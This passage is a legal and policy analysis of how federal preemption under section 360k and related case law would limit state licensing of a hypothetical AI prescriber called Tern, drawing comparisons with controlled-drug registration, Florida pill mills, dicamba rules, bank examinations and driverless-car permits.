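*Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) concerned bone screws that surgeons had put in patients' spines. The maker had failed to get clearance for spinal use, then obtained clearance with a consultant's help by describing the screws as intended for the long bones of the arms and legs. Injured patients sued the consultant, arguing that the FDA would not have cleared the screws if it had known the truth. All nine justices rejected the claim. The FDA has its own powers to investigate and punish fraud against it, and must balance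 their use against other aims, including not interfering with doctors' choices. State-law suits over what a company told the FDA would upset that balance. The preemption was implied, so it did not depend on the wording of section 360k.

*Riegel* concerned how the clause applies to devices with premarket approval, the most demanding FDA route. During heart surgery in 1996, a doctor inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter in Charles Riegel's artery to ten atmospheres, although its label set a limit of eight and warned against using it in arteries like his. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed an emergency bypass. He and his wife sued Medtronic under New York law over the catheter's design, labelling and manufacture.

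Eight justices ruled for Medtronic. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that premarket approval imposes federal requirements, because the FDA reviews the particular device for safety and the maker must then build it with almost no deviation from the approved version. He also found that New York's duties of care are state requirements, because a company that must pay damages for a design is under pressure to change it. Scalia thought juries were less suited than state regulators to weighing a design's risks and benefits, since a jury "sees only the cost of a more dangerous design" and doesn't hear from the patients it helped. Riegel could still have sued over a breach of the FDA's own rules.

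Ginsburg replied that Congress had been worried about state approval systems such as California's and had shown no sign of wanting to end lawsuits. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with her about the history but thought the words Congress chose also covered common-law duties. Although the justices disagreed about lawsuits, none doubted that the clause covered state approval systems. A state that set up its own safety approval for devices would be doing what Congress most clearly meant to control.

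### How much room each FDA route leaves

The effect on a state licence for AI depends first on how the AI reached the market.

| FDA route | Specific federal requirements | State rule that retests the software | State rule on how patients are treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k), ordinary type of device | Few | Has a fair chance under *Lohr* | Usually stands |
| De Novo, or a later 510(k) in the same class | Special controls written for that type of device | At risk if it covers the same matters | Usually stands |
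| Premarket approval | The approved design, manufacture and label | Almost certainly preempted | Usually stands unless it would force a change to the device |

The middle row matters most for Tern, which would probably need a De Novo decision. Special controls, such as the clinical performance data that the FDA required for autonomous eye tests, look much more like device-specific requirements than the equivalence finding in *Lohr* does. In *Dickson v. Dexcom*, which concerned a glucose monitor that had come through De Novo, a federal trial judge held that the clause preempted the patient's state-law claims. BCLP's *New developments in product liability law*, a law firm note, calls the decision "path-breaking", but other courts do not have to follow it.

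If they do, a De Novo decision on Tern would limit what states could require of every later AI prescriber in its class. If the FDA's special controls for that class covered kidney safety, Ohio could hardly add a different kidney test for the software. If the FDA had not addressed kidney safety, Ohio would have a better argument for adding its own test.

Emergency authorization comes with another risk for states. A federal emergency declaration under a separate law, the PREP Act of 2005, can shield the products it covers from nearly all damages suits and displace conflicting state rules, including rules on prescribing.

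The other question is whether the state is regulating the product or the practice. The FDA's regulation protects state licensing of medicine and of occupations that "administer, dispense, or sell devices". This presupposes that the licensed person and the device are separate, but in Tern's case they are not. A state might license Tern's maker as a health care provider and argue that its rules apply to the provider, but that label would probably not settle the matter. Under the regulation, whether a state ban on misbranded devices is preempted depends on how the state interprets and enforces the ban, not on its wording, and a court would probably treat a licence similarly.

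Suppose Ohio's licence requires a 3,000-patient trial before Tern can prescribe. The trial tests the software's safety and effectiveness, however Ohio describes it. If the licence instead requires the company to keep a doctor on call, obtain consent and answer complaints within a day, those requirements resemble the rules that already apply to clinics.

*Buckman* also limits enforcement. If Tern's maker had hidden test failures from the FDA, Ohio probably could not punish the company for deceiving the agency, but it could punish the company for lying to Ohio. A state that wants that power should collect its own sworn statements rather than rely only on a copy of the FDA file.

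### The Roundup decision

The Supreme Court's decision in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026) strengthened the company's side of these arguments. John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and blamed it for his non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which approves pesticide labels, had repeatedly concluded that the active ingredient was not likely to cause cancer and had not required a warning.

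Federal pesticide law bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, which is almost the same wording as section 360k. On 25 June 2026 the justices ruled 7–2 for Monsanto. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that *Riegel* was "dispositive". He reasoned that the EPA's approval of a label is itself a requirement, because the manufacturer has to use that label until the agency approves or requires a change. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, disagreed. In her view the federal requirement was the general duty to give adequate warnings, and Missouri's law imposed the same duty.

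After this decision, states will find it harder to argue that FDA approval is only permission. If the FDA had approved Tern's on-screen warnings without one about herbal supplements, a state law requiring that warning would probably fail wherever the company had to keep to the approved text. But the justices did not overrule *Lohr*, and a finding of equivalence still establishes much less about a device than premarket approval does. Justice Clarence Thomas, who joined the majority, also questioned how far agency action can displace state law at all, since the Constitution gives that force to federal "Laws" and treaties. No other justice joined his opinion.

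The decision also shows how Congress can combine a uniform product with a state veto. Kavanaugh noted in a footnote that a state could ban a pesticide because a separate provision lets states regulate its sale and use. Section 360k has no such provision, so although Missouri could ban Roundup, it might not be able to ban an approved medical device on the same grounds.

### Drugs that states refused

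Congress never wrote a clause like section 360k for prescription drugs, so disputes over a state's refusal of a drug depend on whether the refusal obstructs what Congress wanted the FDA to do. Courts have reached different conclusions.

In October 2013 the FDA approved Zohydro, a long-acting form of the opioid hydrocodone, although its outside advisers had voted 11 to 2 against it. The product lacked the features that make some opioids harder to crush and inject. In March 2014 Massachusetts declared an emergency and banned it until the maker, Zogenix, added them. In *Zogenix v. Patrick*, Judge Rya Zobel blocked the ban within weeks. The FDA had found the drug safe and effective in the form Zogenix was selling, and she reasoned that letting a state overrule that finding would undermine the agency's work of making drugs available.

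Massachusetts then tried to regulate the prescribers. One rule required doctors to certify that other pain treatments had failed. Zobel blocked that rule too, because it went beyond the FDA's label. She lifted her order when the state changed the wording to say that other treatments were inadequate, as the label did. The state kept some control over the drug's use, as long as its rule did not contradict the FDA's judgement about which patients should have it.

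In *GenBioPro v. Raynes* (2025), by contrast, a federal appeals court held by two votes to one that the FDA's approval of mifepristone, a drug used in abortions, did not displace West Virginia's ban on nearly all abortions. GenBioPro, which makes a generic version, had argued that the ban frustrated the special safety programme under which the FDA approved the drug, because Congress had told the FDA to balance a drug's risks against patients' access to it. The majority held that Congress had given the FDA the job of making approved drugs safe to use, not of ensuring that every state allowed their use. The trial judge had been more receptive to a separate challenge to West Virginia's limits on prescribing by telemedicine, because the FDA had made its own decision about how doctors could safely prescribe the drug.

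The two cases are hard to reconcile completely. One is a trial judge's preliminary ruling about a single product, and the other is an appeals court's decision about a medical procedure. But the states gave different reasons. Massachusetts thought Zohydro was too dangerous, a question the FDA had just decided, while West Virginia objected to abortion regardless of the drug's safety.

A state that banned Tern because it believed Tern made too many mistakes would be in Massachusetts's position. A state that let only humans prescribe, because it wanted an accountable person behind every prescription, would be closer to West Virginia's. Preemption law therefore makes it hard for a state to repeat the FDA's safety review but gives it more freedom to decide what kind of medicine it allows.

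Preemption has mixed effects on the value of a second approval. In the earlier probability model, the gains were largest when the two reviewers looked for different faults. Preemption pushes states towards supervising how a product is used, where they are more likely to find faults that the FDA did not test for. But it also prevents them from correcting the FDA when it has misread the evidence on the product itself.

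*Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006) concerned a state's permission rather than its refusal. Oregon let doctors prescribe lethal drugs to terminally ill patients who asked for them. In 2001 the US attorney general, John Ashcroft, declared that this was not a legitimate medical purpose under the federal law on controlled drugs, so doctors who did it could lose their federal permission to prescribe such drugs. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Oregon. It reasoned that Congress had passed the law to stop drug dealing and had otherwise left the regulation of medical practice to the states. The Court said Congress would have been clear if it had wanted to give one official the power to define proper medicine for the whole country.

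The decision supports Utah's claim that renewing a prescription is medical practice and a matter for the state. It does not defeat the FDA's claim that the software is a device, because Congress explicitly gave the agency power over devices. It would also have little force against H.R. 238, if enacted, because Congress would have spoken clearly.

### H.R. 238 and the clause it leaves alone

Section 360k would still apply if H.R. 238 passed. Suppose the bill is law, the FDA has cleared Tern through De Novo, and Ohio wants to decide for itself whether to allow Tern.

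| Ohio's position | Likely result |
|---|---|
| No statute on AI prescribing | Stands, since Tern lacks the state authorization that the bill requires |
| Statute allows AI to prescribe 12 named drugs | Stands, since the bill requires authorization drug by drug |
| A doctor must be on call and patients must consent | Probably stands, as a rule on medical practice |
| Tern must score 98% on Ohio's own test | At risk, as a requirement on the device's effectiveness |
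| Ohio must approve each new software version | At risk, especially if the FDA has accepted a plan for updates |
| Tern must show a warning the FDA did not require | At risk after *Riegel* and *Monsanto* |

Ohio would have a respectable defence of the last three rules. It could argue that a state that may withhold authorization entirely can also grant it on conditions, and that a court should read the new provision and the old clause so that both have some effect. It could add that section 360k concerns the sale of a device, while Ohio's statute concerns who counts as a prescriber, so Tern could still be sold in the state as a tool for doctors.

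Tern's maker would answer that Congress knew about section 360k and chose not to change it, and that courts are reluctant to find that one statute has repealed part of another without saying so. The bill calls for the state to authorize an AI "to prescribe the drug involved". That wording suggests that a state may choose drugs, but not that it may set an accuracy score. A court might accept either reading.

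If the company won, the judge would also have to decide what happened to the rest of Ohio's law. If the judge struck down only the 98% rule, the law would authorize an AI that the legislature never meant to allow. Ohio could prevent this by writing into the law that the authorization ends if a court strikes down any of its conditions. The company would then have little to gain from suing, because winning would end Tern's right to prescribe.

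Without such a provision, a cautious state would be safest authorizing no AI prescribers, because a refusal is hardest to challenge when the state never acts. Conditions that separate good systems from bad ones would be the most open to challenge. Some states might then keep out every AI prescriber, including the safe ones, while others admitted whatever the FDA had cleared. Neither group would do the second review that gives dual approval its value.

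Adding one sentence to the bill would settle the question. The sentence could say either that section 360k does not apply to conditions in a state's authorization, or that a state may choose the drugs but may not set requirements for the software.

### The case for one product standard

Thomason and colleagues propose a broader version of the second approach, with a preemption clause covering all health care AI and a better federal review. States would still regulate how clinicians use the tools. Coauthor Larry Bucshon was vice chair of the House health subcommittee, where earlier versions of H.R. 238 stalled.

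Thomason and colleagues' main premise is that a device is equally safe and effective in every state. They think states should decide matters on which local values or resources differ, such as zoning or the length of a hunting season, but not product standards, which they put in the same category as which side of the road people drive on. They count about 450 AI bills in 45 states and the District of Columbia in 2024, of which 113 became law, and note that many define "high-risk" AI so broadly that they accidentally cover medical devices. They argue that a start-up founded by a doctor would struggle to follow all the state laws, while a large company could afford the lawyers. They also expect some developers to favour states with lax rules.

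They propose pairing preemption of state law with a new, voluntary FDA route for fully autonomous software, so that preemption does not leave a gap. Developers would be responsible for monitoring their software after launch, and the agency would hire more software engineers. They contrast this with the moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate removed from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

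The history supports part of Thomason and colleagues' argument. A national review was plainly better than suing over one dangerous device at a time, especially as the FDA sometimes had to persuade a judge that the device was legally a drug. But California acted six years before Congress did. If a preemption clause for AI took effect before the FDA was ready, no state could step in early as California did. Their proposal therefore depends on the order of events, and it would be safest if the clause applied only to types of AI for which the FDA had already set requirements, as its regulation on section 360k now provides for devices.

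Their premise is also weaker for software than for a catheter, which bursts at the same pressure in Ohio and Idaho. Tern's error rate depends on who uses it, how many patients have untreated kidney disease and whether a clinic follows up, so two states could reach different conclusions about it and both be correct.

The division between product and use is even harder to apply when no clinician is using the tool. If "use" includes whether an AI may prescribe at all, the states would keep the veto that H.R. 238 gives them. If it covers only what clinicians do with AI, the federal government alone would decide whether to allow Tern. Thomason and colleagues describe their clause as a minimum "floor" for safety, but it also sets a maximum because it bars additional requirements.

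### What patients lose when they cannot sue

The opposing argument is that FDA review misses some risks that state law and lawsuits catch. Ginsburg quoted a former chief counsel of the FDA, who wrote in 1997 that state liability provided "a significant, yet distinct, layer of consumer protection", because even a thorough review cannot foresee every risk. The agency later took Medtronic's side in *Riegel*. The 1976 law gives injured patients no federal right to compensation, so if their state claims fail, they may recover nothing from the manufacturer. Members of Congress introduced bills to reverse *Riegel* soon after the decision, but none became law.

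The loss is limited because few devices go through premarket approval. In 2005 the FDA let 3,148 devices onto the market through 510(k) and gave premarket approval to 32. Patients can also still bring claims based on a breach of FDA rules, though they may need to know a good deal about the company's internal records to do so. Defenders of preemption add that lawsuits are slow, and that many victims of the Dalkon Shield received between $750 and $2,000 after its maker went bankrupt.

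The gap could be wider for an autonomous prescriber than for a catheter, because Riegel could at least have sued the doctor who inflated the balloon too far. Suppose Tern has premarket approval and prescribes a dangerous dose because its approved design includes no question about kidney disease. A doctor who made that mistake could be sued for malpractice, but *Riegel* would probably bar the same claim against Tern's maker because it would in effect challenge the design. The patient could then have less legal protection than if a doctor had written the prescription, even in a state that had declared the company liable as a health care provider.

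A state could try to close the gap by making compensation a condition of authorization. Ohio might require the company to pay into a fund for anyone harmed by Tern's prescriptions, whether or not the design was at fault. Such a rule would not dictate how the company builds Tern, so it should be easier to defend than a damages award, though no court appears to have ruled on one for an AI device.

### Measured effects of preemption

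There is little direct evidence on whether preemption makes devices safer or speeds up innovation, and such evidence is hard to produce. Congress introduced federal review and restricted the states in the same 1976 statute, so a change in injuries afterwards could be due to either. *Riegel* later created a possible comparison, because it shielded makers with premarket approval and left most 510(k) makers exposed. But the FDA reserves premarket approval for riskier devices, so a difference in recalls or deaths between the two groups might have nothing to do with lawsuits.

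Medtronic sold Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connected a defibrillator to the heart, under premarket approval. Doctors in Minneapolis reported in 2007 that some of the wires were fracturing, and Medtronic withdrew the product that October, after surgeons had implanted it in more than 200,000 patients. Federal judges applied *Riegel* and dismissed the patients' suits, although Medtronic later paid $268 million to settle claims. The company withdrew the wire four months before the *Riegel* decision, when it could still expect to face juries, so the withdrawal is not evidence that manufacturers act just as quickly without that threat.

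In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that state laws limiting the liability of doctors and hospitals were followed by fewer medical device patents. One explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits want equipment that helps them avoid mistakes, and companies invent it. This counts against the assumption that less liability always means more innovation.

Their later study, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), found the opposite effect elsewhere in the industry. Around 1990, after lawsuits over jaw and breast implants, large chemical companies that supplied implant materials became much more exposed to claims. Implant patenting then fell sharply compared with patenting of other devices, because suppliers who earned little from implants had no reason to take the risk. Congress protected the suppliers in 1998 but left the implant makers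 liable.

If Tern's maker builds on a general-purpose language model, the company that sells access to that model is in a similar position to those suppliers. Congress could follow the 1998 approach and protect that company from claims over Tern's prescriptions. Tern's maker, which chose the model and earns the fees, would remain responsible to patients.

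## Regimes that already use two regulators: controlled drugs, pesticides and banks

No AI prescriber has yet had to satisfy both a state and a federal agency, but American doctors, pesticide makers and banks have had to for decades. The arrangements differ considerably among the three fields.

| Regime | What the state decides | What the federal agency decides | How the decisions connect |
|---|---|---|---|
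| Controlled drugs | Whether a person may practise and prescribe | Whether to register that person to handle controlled drugs | No federal registration without state authority |
| Pesticides | Whether and how people may sell and use a product there | Whether a product may go on sale, and with what label | A state can restrict what the EPA allows but cannot allow what it prohibits |
| State-chartered banks | The charter, then every other examination | Deposit insurance, then every other examination | Examiners take turns at the same bank |
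| Federal water permits | Whether a project meets the state's water standards | Whether to issue the permit | No permit unless the state certifies the project or gives up its say |

### One doctor with two permissions

A doctor who prescribes opioids, stimulants or other controlled drugs needs both state permission and a DEA registration. As the Fifth Circuit explained in *DeWitt v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2025), federal law requires an applicant for registration to have authority under the law of the state where they practise. Federal law defines a practitioner as a physician or other person "licensed, registered, or otherwise permitted" to handle such drugs there. "Otherwise permitted" is looser than H.R. 238's requirement of a state statute covering the drug. A waiver like Utah's might therefore meet the federal definition, if a court accepted that software or its maker could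 be the "person".

When a state suspends, revokes or denies a registration holder's licence, the DEA "may" suspend or revoke the federal registration, but this is not automatic. Maria DeWitt, a nurse in Texas, could prescribe only under an agreement with a supervising doctor. Her last agreement ended in June 2023, and she was retraining for another career. The DEA revoked her registration, although it did not accuse her of misconduct. The DEA reasons that Congress defined a practitioner as someone with state authority, so a person without that authority cannot keep a registration.

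The judges overturned the revocation in October 2025. Texas had taken nothing away from DeWitt, who still held her nursing licence and prescriber number. The judges read the requirement of current state authority as a test for new applicants. They noted that under the DEA's theory, a nurse could lose a registration over a week's gap between jobs.

H.R. 238 would avoid this problem, because an AI would stop being a practitioner as soon as either approval ended. But the DEA's slower procedure produces an order that the prescriber can contest and a status that a pharmacy can look up, and the bill provides for neither.

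### What the federal check adds

When a doctor first applies for registration, the DEA mostly repeats the state's work. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Registration Process for Medical Practitioners* (2026), a DEA specialist checks the applicant's address and Social Security number, looks up the state licence on the board's website, and searches one DEA database and two commercial ones. The agency had 81 specialists in July 2025. Over three years, they handled about 672,000 applications, or roughly eleven per person per working day. They also gave training sessions and answered enquiries.

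The DEA's computer system approved another 1.5 million renewals without review by a specialist. The agency objects to the term "auto-approved" because doctors who renew must complete a six-part form and certify their answers. The DEA asks doctors to tick a box to confirm that they have done the eight hours of addiction training Congress now requires.

Auditors looked up 300 registered practitioners in ten states and found that 297 had an active state licence. The sample was not random, so the figure does not describe all registrants, but an earlier and much larger check had a similar result. GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, found 764 potentially ineligible people among about 1.4 million registrations in 2014, including some who were dead, in prison for drug crimes or without state authority. Registration evidently lets few unlicensed people through, mainly because the states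 license applicants first.

The DEA often did not add scrutiny where it could have. Eight of the 300 practitioners had arrests and probation on their state records. DEA staff should have referred all eight for further review but referred only two. The agency later examined the other six and found no misconduct involving controlled drugs. Fewer than 700 investigators cover more than 1.9 million practitioners after they register. These investigators have worked mainly from complaints, as state medical boards do, though the DEA says it has added some practitioners to its inspection schedule for 2026.

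### Florida's pain clinics

Requiring both state and DEA approval did little to restrain Florida's pain clinics, which in the late 2000s sold large quantities of opioids with little medical justification. In 2010, 98 of the 100 American doctors who dispensed the most oxycodone from their own offices worked in Florida. The state and the DEA had each approved the doctors' credentials, but neither approval depended on how a clinic made its money, and clinics that both wrote and filled prescriptions earned more by selling more pills. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) reports that two federal operations in the state in 2011 and 2012 led the DEA to suspend 63 registrations, and that registrants surrendered more than 80.

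Florida then began to regulate the clinics themselves, requiring them to register with the state from January 2010 and tightening the rules that October. In February 2011 federal and state officers raided clinics across Florida. In July the legislature banned doctors from dispensing the more tightly controlled drugs from their offices, and from September pharmacies and other dispensers had to report to a new state database.

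*Decline in Drug Overdose Deaths After State Policy Changes* (Johnson, Paulozzi and colleagues, 2014) counted the deaths that Florida's medical examiners attributed to each drug.

| Drug | Deaths in 2010 | Deaths in 2012 | Change in death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All overdoses | 3,201 | 2,666 | −17.7% |
| Oxycodone | 1,516 | 735 | −52.1% |
| Alprazolam (a sedative) | 981 | 639 | −35.6% |
| Morphine | 262 | 414 | +56.2% |
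| Heroin | 48 | 108 | +122.4% |

Overdose deaths had risen by 61% between 2003 and 2009, so this was a sharp reversal. Deaths fell most for the drugs that the clinics favoured. The number of doctors dispensing oxycodone in very high volumes fell from 98 in 2010 to 13 in 2012 and none in 2013. Some users probably switched to morphine or heroin, but heroin deaths rose by only 60, while deaths from opioid painkillers as a group fell by 668.

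Johnson and colleagues had no comparable data from a state that had not changed its rules, and could not say how much each measure contributed. They also could not tell whether patients with real pain lost treatment. The death rates declined steadily from 2011, with no sudden drop after any one law or raid. In late 2010 the maker of OxyContin, a long-acting form of oxycodone, had also introduced tablets that were harder to abuse.

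Later studies addressed the first problem by comparing Florida with North Carolina. Kennedy-Hendricks, Richey and colleagues (2016), in *Opioid overdose deaths and Florida's crackdown on pill mills*, estimated that Florida's actions saved 1,029 lives over 34 months, with the gap between the two states widening each year. People in North Carolina presumably took the same reformulated tablets, so the new tablets alone are unlikely to explain the difference. Guy and Zhang, in *Effect of State Policy Changes in Florida on Opioid-Related Overdoses*, used hospital records up to 2015 to estimate that there were 13,532 fewer emergency visits and admissions for prescription opioid overdoses (range 8,223 to 18,842). They found no significant effect on heroin overdoses. They credit the clinic laws more than the database, because Florida did not require doctors to consult it and such databases have had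 limited effects elsewhere.

A comparison with one state is still weak evidence. *Dynamic Changes in the Distribution of Hydrocodone and Oxycodone in Florida* notes that opioid distribution fell at about the same time in Delaware, Maryland and Virginia, even though they had set up their databases in quite different years, so something besides state rules may have contributed. A December 2025 study by Mizushima, Powell and colleagues examined clinic laws in 11 states. Penn LDI's *Securing Abandoned Houses May Prevent Fatal Opioid Overdoses* reports that the laws cut opioid shipments to practitioners by 74%, and that deaths fell by more than the drop in prescribing would suggest, as one would expect if the laws mainly removed the worst prescribing.

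The benefit to overall overdose deaths did not last. *The evolving epidemiology of opioid use disorder* reports 7,827 overdose deaths in Florida in 2022, nearly three times as many as in 2012, with fentanyl the main opioid involved. *Dynamic Changes* raises the possibility that the crackdown pushed users towards fentanyl. But the 11-state study found little sign of such a shift, and fentanyl deaths rose nationwide, including in states that had never had a clinic law.

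None of this work separates the effects of Florida's actions from those of the DEA's. The agency's raids and suspensions were part of the crackdown, and about 46% of its immediate suspension orders nationwide in 2010–2012 were in Florida. But the DEA had been slow to use its powers. It also sets the amount of oxycodone that manufacturers may produce, and the 2013 limit was more than four times the 2002 limit. When it tried to revoke a registration through its ordinary process, its head took an average of 302 days to decide after a judge's recommendation, and the prescriber could keep prescribing in the meantime.

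A prescriber could also get around the DEA by moving to another state. One of the agency's lawyers described a doctor who lost a registration for serious misconduct, moved, applied to a different DEA field office, and got a new registration despite the first office's objections. Forum shopping can therefore continue under a national regulator if its offices decide separately.

### Dicamba and the state that saw the damage

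The EPA first registers a pesticide and approves its label, and the manufacturer then registers the product in each state where it wants to sell it. State registration is often a matter of forms and fees, but a state may also limit sale and use, as the Roundup decision acknowledged. The U.S. Code's *Title 7—Agriculture* also lets a state register additional uses of a federally registered product. The EPA can disapprove such a registration, but must first give the state its reasons and time to respond.

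Dicamba, a weedkiller that farmers have used for decades, tested this division when seed companies developed soybeans and cotton that could survive it. Farmers could now spray it over growing crops in the summer. In hot weather, dicamba can evaporate from one field and drift onto a neighbour's, and very small doses damage ordinary soybeans. For the 2017 season, the EPA approved new versions that were supposed to evaporate less.

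Arkansas was more cautious from the start. It refused to approve Monsanto's version because university scientists had not been able to test how readily it evaporated, but it approved a version from BASF, another chemical company. That summer the state received close to 1,000 complaints of crop damage. In July it banned the sale and use of dicamba on crops for 120 days, and then barred spraying for most of the 2018 growing season. Monsanto sued but did not get the ban lifted. The EPA tightened the federal label in October 2017, after the growing season ended.

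The federal registration was the less stable of the two. Federal courts struck down the EPA's approvals in 2020 and 2024, according to RFD News' *EPA Greenlights Over-the-Top Dicamba Use Through 2027*. The first court found that the EPA had understated the damage farmers were already reporting. In February 2026 the EPA approved three dicamba products again, for two seasons and in 34 states, according to AgWeb's *EPA Reinstates Dicamba for 2026 Registration in Cotton and Soybeans*. The National Agricultural Law Center's *Dicamba FAQs & Resources* gives the expiry date as 8 February 2028, so the EPA will have to reconsider the approvals even if no one complains.

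The two regulators now control the same hazard differently, and a farmer in Arkansas has to obey both. Under the EPA (2026) rule, if the forecast is between 85 and 95°F on the day of spraying or the day after, a farmer may treat only half of the remaining dicamba-tolerant acres in a county, and must wait at least two days before treating the rest. At 95°F or above, nobody may spray. The agency dropped its cutoff dates, but the Arkansas Department of Agriculture (2026) has kept the state's own date of 30 June. The federal rule follows the cause of the problem more closely, since heat makes dicamba evaporate. The state rule is much easier to enforce, because an inspector who sees a farmer spraying in July needs no forecast or acreage records to know that the farmer has broken it.

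The rules also burden cotton and soybean growers, who pressed hard for approval because some weeds no longer respond to other products. No study comparable with the Florida work appears to have measured how much damage the state limits prevented. A fall in complaints would be weak evidence that the limits worked, because many farmers plant dicamba-tolerant seed to protect their crops from neighbours' spraying and then have no damage to report, even if just as much of the chemical drifts.

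Arkansas's experience is relevant to Tern, the hypothetical AI prescriber, in two ways. The state sensibly asked for independent tests before launch, but this did not prevent the damage, because the product it allowed could still harm crops. It could respond within weeks because it had the complaints and needed nobody's permission to limit use. If Tern caused a cluster of falls among elderly patients in Ohio, Ohio could respond as quickly only if its law let officials suspend Tern without asking the legislature first.

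### Bank examiners who take turns

A new state bank needs a charter from its state and, in nearly every case, deposit insurance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). This is close to dual approval, but the best evidence concerns supervision after a bank opens. Examiners visit each bank and rate its condition from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious danger), based on factors such as capital, loans and management. At many state-chartered banks, state examiners alternate visits with examiners from the FDIC or the Federal Reserve.

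*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare state and federal examiners. It compares each bank's ratings under both, because a comparison of average ratings would also reflect the different mixes of banks that states and federal agencies supervise. The law sets the timetable, so a bank does not get a federal examiner because it is in trouble. Any consistent change in a bank's rating when the other examiner arrives must therefore come mostly from the examiner.

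Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, although both apply the same rules. Federal Reserve examiners made 76% of the downgrades at banks the Fed shared with a state, and FDIC examiners made 65% at banks the FDIC shared. State examiners undid part of this by raising ratings more often. In the first version that Agarwal and colleagues (2012) circulated, banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and made lower profits under federal examiners. The banks probably had to admit to losses they already had, since their borrowers are unlikely to have become less reliable each time a federal examiner arrived.

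The banks' later outcomes suggest that many of the federal downgrades were justified and that the state examinations delayed the remedy. Problem banks and failures were more common in states whose examiners were lenient compared with federal ones. Agarwal and colleagues (2013) report that a state's leniency towards a particular bank also predicted severe distress at that bank later.

State regulators complained that two of the four researchers worked for the Federal Reserve System and had not consulted them about the data. The complaint has some merit, but the rotation makes it hard for a researcher's sympathies to produce the result.

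The 2012 version attributed some of the gap to regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to influence its own regulator, and to differences in staff. The 2013 version instead attributed it to state regulators caring more about the local economy and having fewer people and less money. It found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient toward banks that might later hire them.

How federal and state examinations are combined also affects how soon a troubled bank is downgraded. Suppose a bank's loans go bad, and at each visit a federal examiner would downgrade it 60% of the time and a state examiner 30%. These figures are invented to keep the two-to-one ratio, and they ignore upgrades. With one visit a year, the downgrade would take 1.7 years on average if every examiner were federal and 3.3 years if every examiner were from the state. If they alternated, it would take 1.9 years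 starting with a federal visit and 2.4 starting with a state visit. If both examined the bank every year and either could downgrade it, the average would be 1.4 years, at twice the cost. Rotation saves money, but it gives the bank a more lenient examiner every other year. Dual approval is closer to having both examine the bank every year, since either regulator can refuse approval on its own.

Two examiners may also help each other in ways that ratings don't measure. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, mentions the suggestion that bankers talk more openly to a friendly state examiner because they fear the federal one. It also cites Washington Mutual, the largest bank failure in US history, as a warning, because poor coordination between the FDIC and the Office of Thrift Supervision let problems grow. Both agencies were federal, so coordination between two regulators can fail even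 when neither is a state agency.

### A state veto that runs out

A state can also lose its veto by being slow. Under section 401 of the Clean Water Act, a company that needs a federal permit for a project that may discharge into protected waters must ask the state to certify that the project meets its water standards. Reed Smith's *EPA proposes overhaul of water permit sign off rules*, a law firm's note, explains that the state can refuse, agree, or agree on conditions that become part of the federal permit. If the state does not act within a reasonable time, and at most a year, it loses that power. States used to gain time by having companies withdraw and resubmit applications, until a federal appeals court rejected the practice in 2019 in a case brought by the Hoopa Valley Tribe. The federal energy regulator then ruled that New York had waived its power over the Constitution Pipeline,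 a gas project that the state had refused to certify, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. In January 2026 the EPA proposed rules that would make it harder for states to block projects and would require the applicant's support for any later change to a certification (EPA 2026). Applied to AI, the requirement for the applicant's support would stop Ohio from tightening Tern's conditions after a bad year unless Tern's maker agreed. The one-year limit is more defensible, because it prevents a state from blocking a project simply by failing to act, which H.R. 238 would allow.

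### What separated a useful second review from a duplicate

The DEA's check of a doctor's state licence is the least useful second check described here, because the agency only confirms what the state regulator has already decided. State AI offices could easily do the same. An Idaho official who issues a licence after confirming that Tern has FDA clearance learns nothing new about Tern. Florida's clinic laws and Arkansas's spraying limits were more useful because they covered matters that the earlier approvals had left out, namely how a business earned its money and what happened in neighbouring fields in July.

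Both states also acted on evidence that did not exist at the time of the first approval. Arkansas's refusal of Monsanto's product came closest to a successful check before launch, but it did not protect the state's soybeans. This favours a second regulator that monitors results and can restrict use quickly over one that reviews the application again. The evidence is only moderate, because researchers can count overdose deaths after a crackdown far more easily than harms that a refusal prevented.

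Being close to the problem made Arkansas stricter than the federal agency but made state bank examiners more lenient, probably because the harm falls on different people. Drifting dicamba damages the crops of local farmers, who complain to local officials. A strict bank examiner can reduce lending in a town this year, while the federal insurance fund bears much of the loss if the bank fails later. Florida's clinics resemble the banks because many of their customers came from other states and took the pills home. A state that approves an AI prescriber has good reason to be careful when the patients it could harm live there. Under reciprocity, that reason is weaker because most of the patients may live elsewhere.

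A second regulator's decision also has to stay in force. State examiners reversed some federal downgrades at the next visit, and the DEA gave a new registration to a doctor whose old one it had revoked. But Arkansas's 30 June cutoff survived both the 2024 court ruling against the federal registration and the EPA's decision to drop its own dates, because the state can restrict use without the EPA's agreement. For an AI prescriber, the equivalent would be a state suspension that stays in force until that state lifts it, and that the FDA and every other state learn about on the day it begins.

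## Driverless cars: state permits without federal approval before launch

Florida's clinic laws and Arkansas's limits on dicamba addressed problems that appeared after the first approval. Driverless cars, which already carry paying passengers in several American cities, raise the same problem for autonomous AI. Federal agencies usually don't approve the driving software before launch, so any advance check comes from the state.

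### Federal standards, exemptions and recalls

Under a system Congress set up in 1966, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes federal standards for features such as brakes, mirrors and airbags. Manufacturers test their own vehicles, certify that they comply and start selling. NHTSA can investigate afterwards, seek a recall and fine the maker. No standard yet covers how well software drives. Waymo, a sister company of Google, could therefore fit its equipment to an ordinary electric Jaguar that already met the standards and launch without a federal decision on the software.

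Federal law bars a state from setting its own standard for any aspect of vehicle performance that a federal standard covers. No federal standard covers automated driving, so states can require permits.

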